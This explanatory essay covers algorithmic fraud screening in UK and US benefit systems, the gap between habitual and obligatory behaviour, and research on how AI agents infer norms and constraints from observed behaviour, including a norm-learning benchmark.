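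The National Audit Office describes how a review works. The department uses simple rules to select claims whose activity, behavior or circumstances suggest a higher risk of error, and chooses some others at random. An agent gives the claimant two weeks to provide evidence, then interviews them by telephone. The department may suspend payments to people who miss the deadline. If the agent finds a mistake, the department corrects the payment, but cases of suspected fraud go to a separate counter-fraud team.

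The agents check the claim against the law, so an unusual pattern does not by itself create a debt. But claimants still have to explain the pattern, and most of them have done nothing wrong. In 2024-25 the agents reviewed 924,000 claims and found something incorrect in 20% of them, so roughly 740,000 were correct.

Repeated reviews place a heavy burden on some claimants. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that there were significant questions about whether the process could remain fair. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a disabled woman said that repeated reviews had "destroyed" her life and that the department knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. These accounts can't establish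 how common such harm is, but they show that claimants can be reviewed again even after their claims are found correct.

DWP also uses machine learning to screen requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people who cannot wait for their first regular one. Since May 2022, a model trained on past claims has scored each request for its risk of fraud. The department pauses payment on requests above a threshold until a caseworker has reviewed them. It mixes these high-risk requests with a control group and withholds the scores, so caseworkers do not know which ones the model flagged. This precaution is sensible because a caseworker who knew that a request had scored high might look harder for a reason to refuse it.

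The department found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The median delay was one day. However, the model referred too many requests from people aged 45 and over and from non-UK nationals, relative to the fraud caseworkers then confirmed. Couling told the Public Accounts Committee that pensioners and people from abroad usually cannot claim Universal Credit, but some can, such as a pensioner with a younger partner. The model had learned the usual pattern and flagged the lawful exceptions. This explains the referrals of pensioners better than those of people in their late forties.

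Couling also argued that a higher referral rate for a protected group does not prove unfairness, because fraudsters may pretend to belong to the group, for example by falsely claiming to be disabled to get more money. This is a fair objection to comparing referral rates alone, but the department had compared referrals with confirmed fraud, which already allowed for a group's higher fraud rate. It could not make this comparison for disability or race, because too few claimants had answered its equality questionnaire.

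### Two British statements about AI

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a member of parliament, asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share of those referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The department replied on October 22 that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave none of the figures Spencer had requested.

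Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing an AI model to identify Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews. The department said that staff would make all the decisions.

The two statements are consistent because a review comes before an investigation. The model helps choose a claim, and an agent reviews it and may refer it to the counter-fraud team. The October answer is correct because of the word "directly", and it also fits the advances model, which sends requests to caseworkers instead of investigators. But a claimant could still end up under investigation because a model chose their claim for review.

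The distinction matters to the claimant because an agent who has read their bank statements and talked to them has better grounds for suspicion than a risk score provides. It also makes it harder to hold the department accountable for its models. If the department counts only direct referrals by the models, the total is zero, even if many investigations begin with a claim that a model selected. To answer Spencer's question properly, the department would need to record how each claim was selected and track it to its outcome.

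Couling had already told the Public Accounts Committee in December 2025 that the department's work on further models was "exploratory", but that it would probably deploy those it had developed to see whether they were worth expanding. Couling doubted that machine learning could do much against fraud, because fraudsters tend not to follow open patterns, and said that Australia, the Netherlands and Spain had got into "a bit of a mess" with similar work.

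### American states look for food-benefit errors

US states have a new financial reason to check SNAP claims. The federal government used to pay the full cost of benefits, but under a 2025 law, most states with a payment error rate of at least 6% will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of it. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was about 10.6%. This rate is a poor measure of fraud because it includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and the errors are largely unintentional. The Trump administration has described the errors as fraud, waste and abuse, which anti-hunger groups call misleading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*.

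Blake reports that several states have bought or built software to reduce their rates. Michigan's MiCARA combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies in a case before the state approves it. In three months, it did 17,500 reviews and identified $150,000 in potential errors, an average of less than $9 per review. Michigan has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case, which is surprising given that the state ran MiDAS. Officials say a specialist, not the software, makes every eligibility decision.

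Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that gives possible errors a risk score so that caseworkers can start with the most likely ones. The vendor, SAS, said the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. At that rate, it would pay for itself in about eight months if the state could recover or prevent all the overpayments. Nevada says the system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same technology for nearly $900,000, and Florida has approved $4 million for machine learning.

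None of these tools is known to hold recipients to their own past behavior. The larger risk is that states will try to lower the main error rate, which determines their bill. That rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away, since the government measures those mistakes separately. Suppose a caseworker is reviewing a flagged application from someone with irregular hours at three jobs. Approving it for the wrong amount could raise the state's error rate, but wrongly rejecting it would not. A state could therefore lower its rate by asking people with irregular incomes for more documents than they can provide.

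### Do the results support the agencies' case?

DWP overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in 2025-26, about 3.2% of its spending on benefits and pensions, and classed £6.8 billion of that as fraud, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The department cannot check every claim and has had trouble recruiting enough staff for its existing reviews. If finding errors means bothering some honest claimants, a good method of choosing claims will bother fewer of them than random selection.

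The figure for fraud is less certain than it sounds because officials do not need to prove intent. They count an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information, or failed to report a change, and there is "a suspicion of fraudulent intent". The department estimates the total from a random sample of claims, so it is much better evidence of how much money is wrongly paid than of how many people intended to commit fraud. The department's own errors also caused £1.1 billion in overpayments and £1.2 billion in underpayments. The auditor objects that the department classes some mistakes as the claimant's even when its own records show what other benefits the person receives.

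It is also unclear whether the targeted reviews choose claims well. Their 20% hit rate in 2024-25 was below the 24% in the random sample for the department's fraud statistics. The department told the National Audit Office that the two figures are hard to compare, because the random sample includes errors as small as 10 pence, while the reviews target larger ones. The reviews also saved 11% more money than expected, and in December 2025 Couling put the latest hit rate at about 28%. The department has also estimated that targeting raises the share of claims with errors by around 12 percentage points. A better test would compare the targeted cases with the random cases already in the program, since the same agents could judge both by the same threshold.

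Up to March 2025, the reviews saved an estimated £581 million and cost about £358 million, or roughly £1.60 saved for each pound spent. The government aims for £3 from such measures. According to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarizes parliamentary documents, Schofield told the committee that the reviews had at first returned £7 per pound, but the department later corrected this to say that it had only initially expected that return. The early figures include the cost of building up a large workforce, and the department expects much higher returns from now on.

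Overpayments of Universal Credit have since fallen, from 9.7% of spending on the benefit in 2024-25 to 8.5% in 2025-26. Most of the fall came from a drop in fraud over earnings, such as self-employed people declaring too little. The reviews may well have contributed, but the department was also changing several other things. The advances model can explain very little of the fall, because it saved only £4.4 million in three years.

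The department has been most successful at preventing overpayments by using better records rather than suspicion. British employers report their employees' pay through the tax system every month, and the designers of Universal Credit defined earnings to match those reports. The department can therefore adjust each payment to what the person earned, and Schofield told the Public Accounts Committee that overpayments linked to employees' wages are "virtually zero". A worker whose pay halves in July gets a larger payment without explaining the change. The method does not work for savings, self-employment or relationships, because Schofield said data on these is usually "only an indication".

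## When does what people usually do tell us what they ought to do?

An organization that penalizes people for a change in their behavior assumes that they should have carried on as before. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, start saying how things ought to be. His point was that facts alone cannot establish an obligation, so any argument for one needs at least one premise about what people ought to do.

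For the employee who downloaded 200 files, the full argument would be:

1. This person usually downloads about 20 files a day.
2. Today they downloaded 200.
3. This person ought to go on as before.
4. Therefore, they did something they ought not to have done.

The log establishes both numbers, but it contains nothing about what the employee ought to do. The missing premise is that employees ought to keep doing what they usually do. That may be true, but Hume's point shows that it needs support from outside the log, such as an agreement or a harm to somebody else. Without that support, the premise is strange, because it would make every change of habit wrong.

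A company could rely on a better premise, such as "employees ought not to take more data than their work requires", but then it would have to find out what the work requires.

The word "expected" can express a prediction, as when a forecaster expects rain, or a demand, as when a teacher expects homework. This makes it easy to miss the gap between what people usually do and what they ought to do. US banking rules refer to the transactions in which a customer would "normally be expected" to engage, and a bank can read the phrase either way.

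### Why people supply the missing premise

Children readily infer what people ought to do from what they usually do. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told participants about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who typically did different things. They then showed participants individuals who conformed and others who did not, such as a Hibble playing with the Glerks' usual toys. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children aged 4 to 13 thought that individuals should behave like their own group and that it was bad if they did not. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a review of how people learn norms, describes children objecting to a group member's unusual taste in music with phrases like "that's not allowed", after hearing only that the group commonly listened to something else.

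In the study by Roberts and colleagues, the tendency weakened with age, and adults did not make the same judgments. But they do something similar in subtler ways. Bear and Knobe (2016), in *Normality*, divided 92 people into three groups and asked about 20 topics, such as hours of television a day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and the third said what amount was normal. People put the average at four hours of television but the normal amount at about three. For 14 of the 20 topics, the "normal" figure fell between the average and the ideal, about twice as many as expected by chance. The average still mattered far more than the ideal. It explained 93% of the variation in "normal" answers by itself, and adding the ideal raised this only to 96%.

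An analyst who reads that an employee's activity is "abnormal" may take the word as mild criticism, although the software has only calculated how far the activity is from an average. Gates and Taylor prefer "baseline" to "normal," which avoids this problem.

Adults also judge common behavior more favorably. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, found that how common a behavior is affects its moral status, whether the behavior is selfish or generous. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that people infer that common behavior is moral and that moral behavior is common, and tend to confuse the two when recalling what they have read.

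The most detailed evidence comes from Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*. Across six studies, 2,671 participants rated a behavior, learned that either 20% or 80% of others did it, and rated it again. Ratings rose after the 80% figure and fell by a smaller amount after the 20% figure. Participants' beliefs about what others consider moral changed more than their own moral beliefs. It is reasonable to infer that a behavior 80% of people choose probably has wide approval, but a mistake to conclude that it is therefore right.

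Deutchman and colleagues also found that learning what others do changed people's judgments about fairness and social conventions more than their judgments about harm or personal preferences. The participants were online volunteers reading short descriptions, so the results do not show how a fraud investigator would react to a real case. They do suggest that people are less inclined to treat a common behavior as a rule when it looks like a matter of taste.

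People may infer what ought to be done from what is usually done partly because of how they explain regularities. Tworek and Cimpian (2016), in *The Role of Biases in Explanation*, proposed that people explain a custom mainly by the nature of the things involved. For example, people may assume that roses are given on Valentine's Day because they are beautiful, and conclude that giving them is good, without considering that the custom might be partly an accident of history. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported this. A manager could make the same mistake with the download log. Twenty files a day may look like the amount the job needs, when it may only reflect how the old storage system split up documents.

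Advice can also become a rule as people pass it on, as Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) showed in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*. They told participants that something was unsafe for Glerks, for example because purple berries were poisonous to them, and asked what a Glerk parent would tell a child. The next group had only those answers to learn from, and so on for four generations. The reasons gradually dropped out, leaving instructions such as "Don't eat the purple berries". Across five unsafe acts, including eating the berries, agreement that the act was forbidden rose from 3.5 to 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 6, and agreement that Glerks were punished for it rose from 3.2 to 3.8.

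The changes are modest, and the experiment began with a danger rather than a habit. But something similar could easily happen in a company. A security analyst tells managers that a sudden large download can be a sign of a stolen password. The managers tell their teams to avoid sudden large downloads, and the next new employee hears only that large downloads are not allowed, even though nobody decided to make that rule.

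### When other people rely on a regularity

Some regularities create obligations. The philosopher David Lewis analyzed one kind in *Convention* (1969). Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, but either side would do. Once nearly everyone in a country drives on the right, each driver has good reason to do the same as long as the others do. Lewis treated conventions as equilibria of coordination games, in which people do best by matching each other and there is more than one way to match. At an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching alone.

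The duty to drive on the right follows from the traffic statistics together with the premise that people ought not to endanger others, because other drivers rely on the convention and anyone who breaks it puts them in danger. The statistics alone do not establish the duty, so Hume's point still holds.

Breaking a convention can also be harmless. As Bicchieri (2014) notes in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, a stranger who bows where everyone else shakes hands may look uncouth, but the others lose nothing noticeable and have no reason to punish the stranger. A convention therefore justifies a penalty only if breaking it would harm people who rely on it.

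In Bicchieri's account, social norms deal with situations where a person's interests conflict with the group's. People follow a social norm on the condition that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that those others think they should follow it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* calls these empirical and normative expectations. Sanctions, such as gossip or ridicule, often back them up.

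Suppose two neighbors share a driveway, and each would like the other to clear the snow. Without a norm, each does best by staying indoors, whatever the other does, so neither shovels. If the neighborhood has a norm of helping, a neighbor who stays indoors while the other shovels faces disapproval. In Bicchieri's model, this disapproval turns the shirker's best outcome of the four into the third best. Each neighbor now does best by shoveling if the other does too.

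A social norm can still be terrible. Bicchieri discusses honor killing, which some communities uphold with strong expectations and severe sanctions. Bicchieri attributes much of the force of social norms to an "ingrained tendency" to conclude that the way things are must be right, and finds that the rights and obligations people feel rest on nothing deeper than long habits of acting and expecting others to act. Mutual expectations can thus explain why people feel bound by a norm, but whether they ought to follow it depends on something else, such as whether it divides a burden fairly.

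### Custom as evidence of reasonable care

When courts decide whether someone took reasonable care, what others in the same trade do is useful evidence, because a precaution that every competent firm takes is probably affordable and worth taking. The best-known limit on this reasoning comes from *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a shipping case decided by a US appeals court in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand.

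In March 1928, the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose*, each towing three barges, lost one barge apiece and its cargo of coal in a gale off New Jersey. Radio reports had forecast worsening weather, and several other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater. The crews of the two tugs missed the reports because the only receivers on board were crew members' own and did not work. The tugs' owner had not supplied any, and only one shipping line regularly did.

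The court held the tugs liable. Hand accepted that in most cases "reasonable prudence is in fact common prudence", but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts therefore make the final decision on what care requires, and some precautions are so important that a whole industry's neglect does not excuse leaving them out. A good receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and would have given the tugs the warning they needed.

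Hand found no custom for the court to overrule, since some tugs had receivers and others did not. Later courts have also deferred to industries more than Hand's words might suggest. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Crofters, Inc.* (1972), a federal court in Ohio wrote that the law overrides an industry's custom only when later technology has made the custom negligent.

Even on that more cautious view, custom is only evidence of how much care the risk calls for. An owner whose tugs had always sailed without radios could not have defended the practice by showing that it was consistent. And an owner who had always carried three receivers would not have been careless merely for cutting back to two.

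### Why a private habit has a weaker claim

Bicchieri asks readers to imagine being the last person alive. Norms of honesty or reciprocity would disappear, because they exist only as long as people collectively believe in them. The survivor could still keep a habit of drinking coffee at seven every morning, because a habit does not depend on what anyone else believes.

The 20 files a day are a habit of this sort. No colleague plans their work around the number, and most probably could not have guessed it. Before the software locked the account, nobody had agreed to the number or disapproved when it changed. A baseline drawn from one person's past behavior therefore usually lacks everything that can make a group's regular behavior binding.

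People seem to sense this difference early in life. *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood* compared actions done by several members of a group with actions done equally often by one member. Preschool children were more likely to show a social preference when the behavior was shared. They also preferred to learn from people who did something new. Most of the other experiments varied how many people did something, so they offer little evidence on whether people condemn someone for departing from their own past behavior.

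A company might reply that its baseline becomes a norm once employees know about it, but this doesn't help justify the first account lock. After a few locks, everyone would expect trouble for unusual downloads, and some might come to think the limit was right, but that expectation did not exist until the company began to enforce the limit. The baseline also fits Bicchieri's account badly, since a limit that applies to one person cannot depend on whether others keep to it.

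Peer baselines are a better guide to what people ought to do if the peers are a real group with shared expectations. The operators in the machine shop Donald Roy studied, who shared a limit on earnings, were such a group. But software often chooses peers who don't know they are peers. The small grocers whose card sales the US government compares have never agreed on an average sale, and none of them depends on the others to keep to it, so a grocer who sells meat in bulk has no obligation to match it.

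### When someone does owe it to others to continue

A person is not obliged to keep up a habit just because others rely on it. According to one story, people in Königsberg set their clocks by Immanuel Kant's afternoon walk. If Kant had stayed at home one day, they would have had no grounds for complaint, because he had never invited them to depend on his walks.

A promise changes this. A shop assistant who has agreed to open at eight each morning wrongs the owner by arriving at ten without a good reason. The record of past arrivals may help show what they agreed, but the obligation comes from the agreement and existed from the first morning.

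Professional routines and safety procedures can also be binding. A pharmacist who has always checked prescriptions for dangerous combinations should not stop today, because patients rely on the check even if they never see it. A factory worker should cut the power before reaching into a machine. In both cases, a change in the person's habits is a useful warning, and their earlier conduct may show that they knew about the risk and could have avoided it. But a worker who has reached into a running machine every day for ten years is also in the wrong, even though their habits haven't changed.

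Sometimes a person's past behavior creates an obligation. Suppose an analyst starts sending sales figures to another team every morning without being asked. After two years, the analyst knows the team uses the figures to set prices. Stopping suddenly could cost the company money, so the analyst ought to warn the team first. Once the team has had time to make other arrangements, the analyst can stop.

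## How do AI agents infer rules from the behavior they observe?

Engineers cannot write down every rule that an AI agent will need in an office or a hospital, so they often let it learn by watching people. But as Hume argued, what people do does not by itself establish what anyone ought to do, so the agent's designers have to supply an assumption. In imitation, they assume that people's actions are worth copying. In inverse reinforcement learning, they assume that people are pursuing goals. In inverse constraint learning, they assume that when people pass up a good option, something prevents them from taking it.

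Suppose a robot has to carry mail between two rooms in an office building. One short corridor and two long ones connect the rooms. Before its first trip, the robot watches ten employees walk from one room to the other, and all ten take a long corridor.

### Copying what people do

A robot that learns by imitation records what people do in each situation and then does the same. This robot would use the long corridors and never the short one. The method is simple because it needs no information about why people walk that way, but the robot can't detect when the reason no longer applies. If the employees were avoiding a wet floor, the robot would keep avoiding the short corridor after the floor had dried. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes a similar problem with social norms. A robot trained on children's stories from 20 years ago could learn parenting norms that are now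 out of fashion.

Imitation also copies habits that people would rather not have. Suppose office workers nearly always click "remind me later" when their computers offer a security update. A program trained to predict their clicks would be right nearly every time. If it then clicked on their behalf, it would keep putting off the update, although most workers would probably prefer a secure computer. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) call this kind of mismatch the inversion problem. The title of their paper, cited in *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a study of how to infer users' motivations, says that algorithms "should infer mental state and not just predict behavior". The program's accuracy would not reveal the mismatch, because it measures only how well the program predicts what the workers do.

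An agent can improve on copying by looking at which behavior turned out well. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a car, each controlled by a player, tried to cross an intersection first. Players lost points for changing speed, earned 50 for crossing first, and both lost heavily if they collided. The researchers collected 3,456 encounters and compared the high-scoring ones with the low-scoring ones. In the high-scoring encounters, it was clear early on who would go first, one player yielded while the other went ahead, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually had priority.

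When paired with humans, an AI model that used these principles scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43% more than pairs of humans. The result suggests that agents can learn more from comparing good and bad encounters than from copying the average one. But the principles describe how to score well in this game, which doesn't establish that anyone had a duty to yield.

### Inferring what people want

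Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goals behind people's behavior, which imitation alone does not do. The algorithm receives a description of the available actions and a record of what people did, then searches for a reward function that would make those actions sensible. A reward function is a set of numbers for how much each outcome is worth to those people. If a robot learns that employees want to reach another room quickly, it can pursue the same goal in a building where it has never seen anyone walk.

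Inferring goals from behavior is difficult because many different goals fit the same behavior. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a way of behaving can be optimal under infinitely many reward functions. For instance, if every outcome is worth zero, any behavior is optimal. Researchers therefore add assumptions to narrow the choice. A common assumption, from the maximum entropy method, is that people choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(reward), so they choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. An option with a reward of 2 is then about 2.7 times as likely as one with a reward of 1.

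In the office building, the algorithm would infer that the short corridor has a low reward. Because nobody used the corridor, lowering its estimated reward keeps improving the fit to the observed behavior, so the estimate falls to the lowest value the designers allow. A robot with a very low reward for the corridor will act as if it were closed, even though the algorithm does not represent rules.

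### Inferring what is forbidden

In inverse constraint learning, the algorithm looks for prohibitions instead. Scobee and Sastry take the rewards as known and ask which constraints would best explain why people did not collect more of them. The probability that a person takes a given route is:

exp(reward of the route) / sum of exp(reward) over all the routes that are open

Suppose the short corridor has a reward of 2 because it saves time, and each long corridor has a reward of 1. Exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72. If all three corridors are open, the probability of choosing a particular long one is:

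2.72 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 2.72) ≈ 0.212

If the short corridor is banned, it is:

2.72 / (2.72 + 2.72) = 0.5

Each employee's choice is therefore about 2.36 times as likely under a ban as without one. Ten independent choices together are about 5,300 times as likely (2.36 to the power of 10).

The evidence for a ban seems overwhelming only when compared with one alternative, that all the corridors are open and the robot's designers have the rewards right. But the door to the short corridor might be stuck. A supervisor might have been standing there that morning, which could lower the corridor's reward from 2 to −3 for employees who wanted to avoid a conversation. Or a noisy machine in the corridor might lower its reward to 0.

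| Explanation | Probability of each choice | Odds in favor of a ban after ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| All corridors open, rewards as assumed | 0.212 | 5,300 to 1 |
| Noisy machine | 0.422 | 5.4 to 1 |
| Watching supervisor | 0.495 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Stuck door | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |

If a noisy machine were the reason employees avoided the corridor, a few would put up with the noise and use it anyway, so seeing more employees avoid it would eventually make that explanation unlikely. More observations would never distinguish a ban from a stuck door, because employees would make exactly the same choices in either case. If stuck doors are three times as common as banned corridors, a stuck door is still three times as likely after 10,000 employees have walked past.

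The base rate also matters for the first row. Scobee and Sastry assume that all possible constraints are equally likely before any behavior is observed. If only one corridor in 1,000 is off limits, the odds in favor of a ban after ten choices are about 5 to 1 instead of 5,300 to 1, even with every other explanation left out.

Scobee and Sastry use "constraint" for anything that the real situation makes either prohibited or infeasible. In their example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak, and the algorithm treats both limits alike. The difference hardly matters for a robot that only needs to deliver mail, because it should take a long corridor whether a door is forbidden or stuck. It would matter a great deal if the building's owner used the same model to report employees who break the rules, because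 someone who managed to open a stuck door would appear to have committed a violation.

### Does the method forbid everything unusual?

Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that if nothing limits the constraints the algorithm may choose, the best-fitting answer is always to ban every action that the demonstrators did not take in each situation. This is the formal counterpart of treating a person's past behavior as the boundary of what they may do. Banning a route that nobody took can only improve the fit, even if nobody had much reason to take it. Suppose there is also a detour through the basement with a reward of −2. If the short corridor is already banned, banning the basement as well makes the ten choices about 1.3 times as likely.

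One algorithm for inferring rules adds one constraint at a time, starting with the one that rules out the most behavior that would otherwise be expected. It stops when another constraint would improve the fit by less than a set threshold. If people avoided both a short corridor and a basement they had little reason to enter, it would probably infer a ban only on the corridor. In a simulated grid where the goal lay to the right, the algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone would have moved that way without the ban. The method responds when people unexpectedly forgo something valuable, so it is more selective than the z-scores used in workplace monitoring, which respond to any large enough change.

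An algorithm that infers constraints from behavior can still infer ones that don't exist. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They had first learned people's preferences from walks across the empty floor, which they describe as a baseline, so that the inferred constraints would represent what had changed. The algorithm correctly detected an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three empty squares of floor as off limits. A lower threshold would have detected more of the obstacle, at the risk of more such mistakes.

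The method also needs every demonstrator to obey the rule. If one of the ten employees had taken the short corridor, the probability of the data under a ban would be zero, whatever the other nine had done. The method therefore misses a real rule that people occasionally break, and it can mistake a habit for a rule if nobody happens to break the habit during the observation. Scobee and Sastry hoped that later work would relax this requirement. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), maximum entropy methods like theirs are among the most studied for inferring constraints where each action has a predictable result.

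### Learning a whole set of rules

People in a group usually follow many rules at once, and some require actions instead of forbidding them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that start with a list of 68 possible rules and a low probability for each. An agent assumes that the others share a set of rules and otherwise pursue their own interests. After each action it sees, it updates every rule by Bayes' rule:

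new probability of the rule ∝ probability of the action if the rule holds × old probability of the rule

The agents eat apples in a simulated orchard, where dirt slowly builds up in a nearby river and stops the apples growing. If an agent walks around a ripe apple on another's land, the rule "do not take apples from other agents' land" becomes more probable, because the agent has passed up an apple it would otherwise have eaten. The inference works as in the corridor example, except that the probabilities allow for some violations.

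A new agent watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. After 300 steps, it had learned 83% of the real rules on average, whereas some earlier methods need millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it had learned were real, which works out to about four real rules out of roughly 13. This share fell as the agent kept watching. A quarter of the way through, it was 47%, although the agent had found far fewer of the real rules by then.

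Some of the false rules were near-duplicates, such as rules about a river 30% and 40% full of dirt, so the figure exaggerates the problem. Others were what Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the newcomer learned that agents may not move when the river is more than 55% full of dirt. No such rule existed, but the cleaners kept the river so clean that nobody had the chance to break it. Similarly, if no project had yet required staff to download 200 files, an office agent might learn that they may not do so.

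The newcomer also made the opposite mistake, doubting a rule that existed. Farmers had a duty to pay the cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. The newcomer gave this duty an average probability of only 0.4 because it could not distinguish a rule that people struggle to keep from the absence of a rule.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then put three learners together without any experienced agents or established rules. The learners tried out possible rules, saw each other apparently complying, and became more confident in those rules. They often came to agree on a set of rules, many of which had no useful function. The experiments involved no punishment. The agents' built-in preference for complying with whatever rules they inferred was enough to turn guesses into shared rules.

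### What sanctions add

A sanction can help an agent distinguish between explanations that fit the same avoidance. If an employee walks down the short corridor and a colleague tells them off, a stuck door would not explain the reprimand. Suppose people object to 90% of breaches when there is a rule, and to 1% of harmless walks when there is none. A single objection then favors a rule by 90 to 1, while a walk that nobody objects to favors the absence of a rule by 99 to 10, or about 10 to 1.

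Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn from both kinds of evidence. In their simulations, an agent can "zap" a nearby agent, which freezes it for a while. All the agents share a record of who had the chance to zap whom, in what situation, and whether they did. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier that sorts behavior into approved and disapproved. The agent then earns a small reward for punishing behavior that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty for punishing anything else.

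In one game, the agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of each color grow faster when more of the field is that color, so everyone does better if the group settles on one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colors, and the other half get twice as much from green. Groups with the classifier agreed on a color more often and earned more than groups without it.

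The agents did not always agree on a good color, however. If they happened to plant many blue berries early on and to punish those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to label planting blue as approved. The group could then settle on blue as an enforced norm, although every agent would have preferred red or green.

The agents also zapped each other for reasons unrelated to norms, such as competition for a berry. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first "norm" the classifiers learned may have been simply to zap anyone who might take a nearby berry. Human sanctions can be just as ambiguous. A colleague who objects to someone using the short corridor may only want to keep the quiet route to themselves.

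Successful enforcement also makes learning harder, because once everyone obeys a rule, there are no new punishments to learn from. In the other game, where agents had to clean up pollution, groups whose classifiers kept learning did well at first and then declined. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifiers from learning after a fixed period. They could not establish why, but one possible explanation is that the classifiers lost the ability to recognize behavior that had died out.

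### Enforcing rules that have no point

Agents can learn to enforce a rule whether or not it does any good. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated world with 24 types of berry, one of which was poisonous. The poison acted only after 100 steps, so agents had trouble working out which berry was poisonous. In some groups, the simulation marked any agent that ate the poisonous berry. Other agents could earn a net 15 points by punishing the marked agent, which lost 35. This taboo helped agents avoid the poison without discovering its effects themselves.

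In other groups, the simulation also marked agents that ate a particular harmless berry. An agent that did not know about the poison could not tell this pointless taboo from the useful one. The pointless taboo made agents learn faster and more reliably to punish violations and to comply, and groups did better in the middle stages of training. Köster and colleagues had expected that extra violations would give agents more practice at enforcement. A later version of the paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, also concludes that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general.

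*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) found a different benefit in other simulations. Groups with many pointless rules that imposed little burden were less likely to collapse when their members wrongly came to doubt that others would punish violations. Pointless rules give people more chances to see whether their group still enforces its rules. This is a fair argument for tolerating some harmless customs, but it depends on the burden being small, and an account lock that keeps someone from working for a day is a substantial burden.

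In the berry experiment, the simulation specified what was taboo, and the agents only had to learn to punish it. The results show how readily agents enforce arbitrary rules they are given, but not how often they would invent such rules from people's habits.

### NormGym

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether current language models can infer an unfamiliar rule when placed among others who follow it. They invented 50 arbitrary norms so that the models could not rely on customs learned in training. Twelve governed access (such as not leaving by the left door), 11 governed procedure (such as moving only on even-numbered turns), 16 set the shape of a queue (such as a zigzag), and 11 governed how people share things (such as giving each of three groups its own exit).

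The model plays a newcomer in a café, shown as a grid with six to ten people in it. It has tasks, such as reaching the counter, then leaving. Breaking the café's norm is physically possible, but the offender loses points and is marked with a red X for one turn. The other people are simple programs, most of which follow the norm. At least one has no information about it, so the model can see violations. Over 200 steps, the model acts and keeps a written statement of what it infers the norm to be.

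The researchers then freeze that statement and test the model in new episodes, both in the same café and in a different place such as a library. They arrange each test so that taking the shortest route breaks the norm. The model achieves "joint success" if it completes the whole task without any violations.

| Newcomer | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new place | Tasks completed, same café |
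|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Humans, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

Four smaller models achieved joint success in at most 4% of tests. The human figures cover 25 of the norms and count only the best performance on each, so they show that people can solve the tests but don't measure how well an average person does.

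When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its joint success more than doubled. Most of its failures therefore came from not learning the rule, and only a small share from being unable to follow it. This gives employers and hospitals a strong practical reason to tell an agent the rules wherever somebody knows them.

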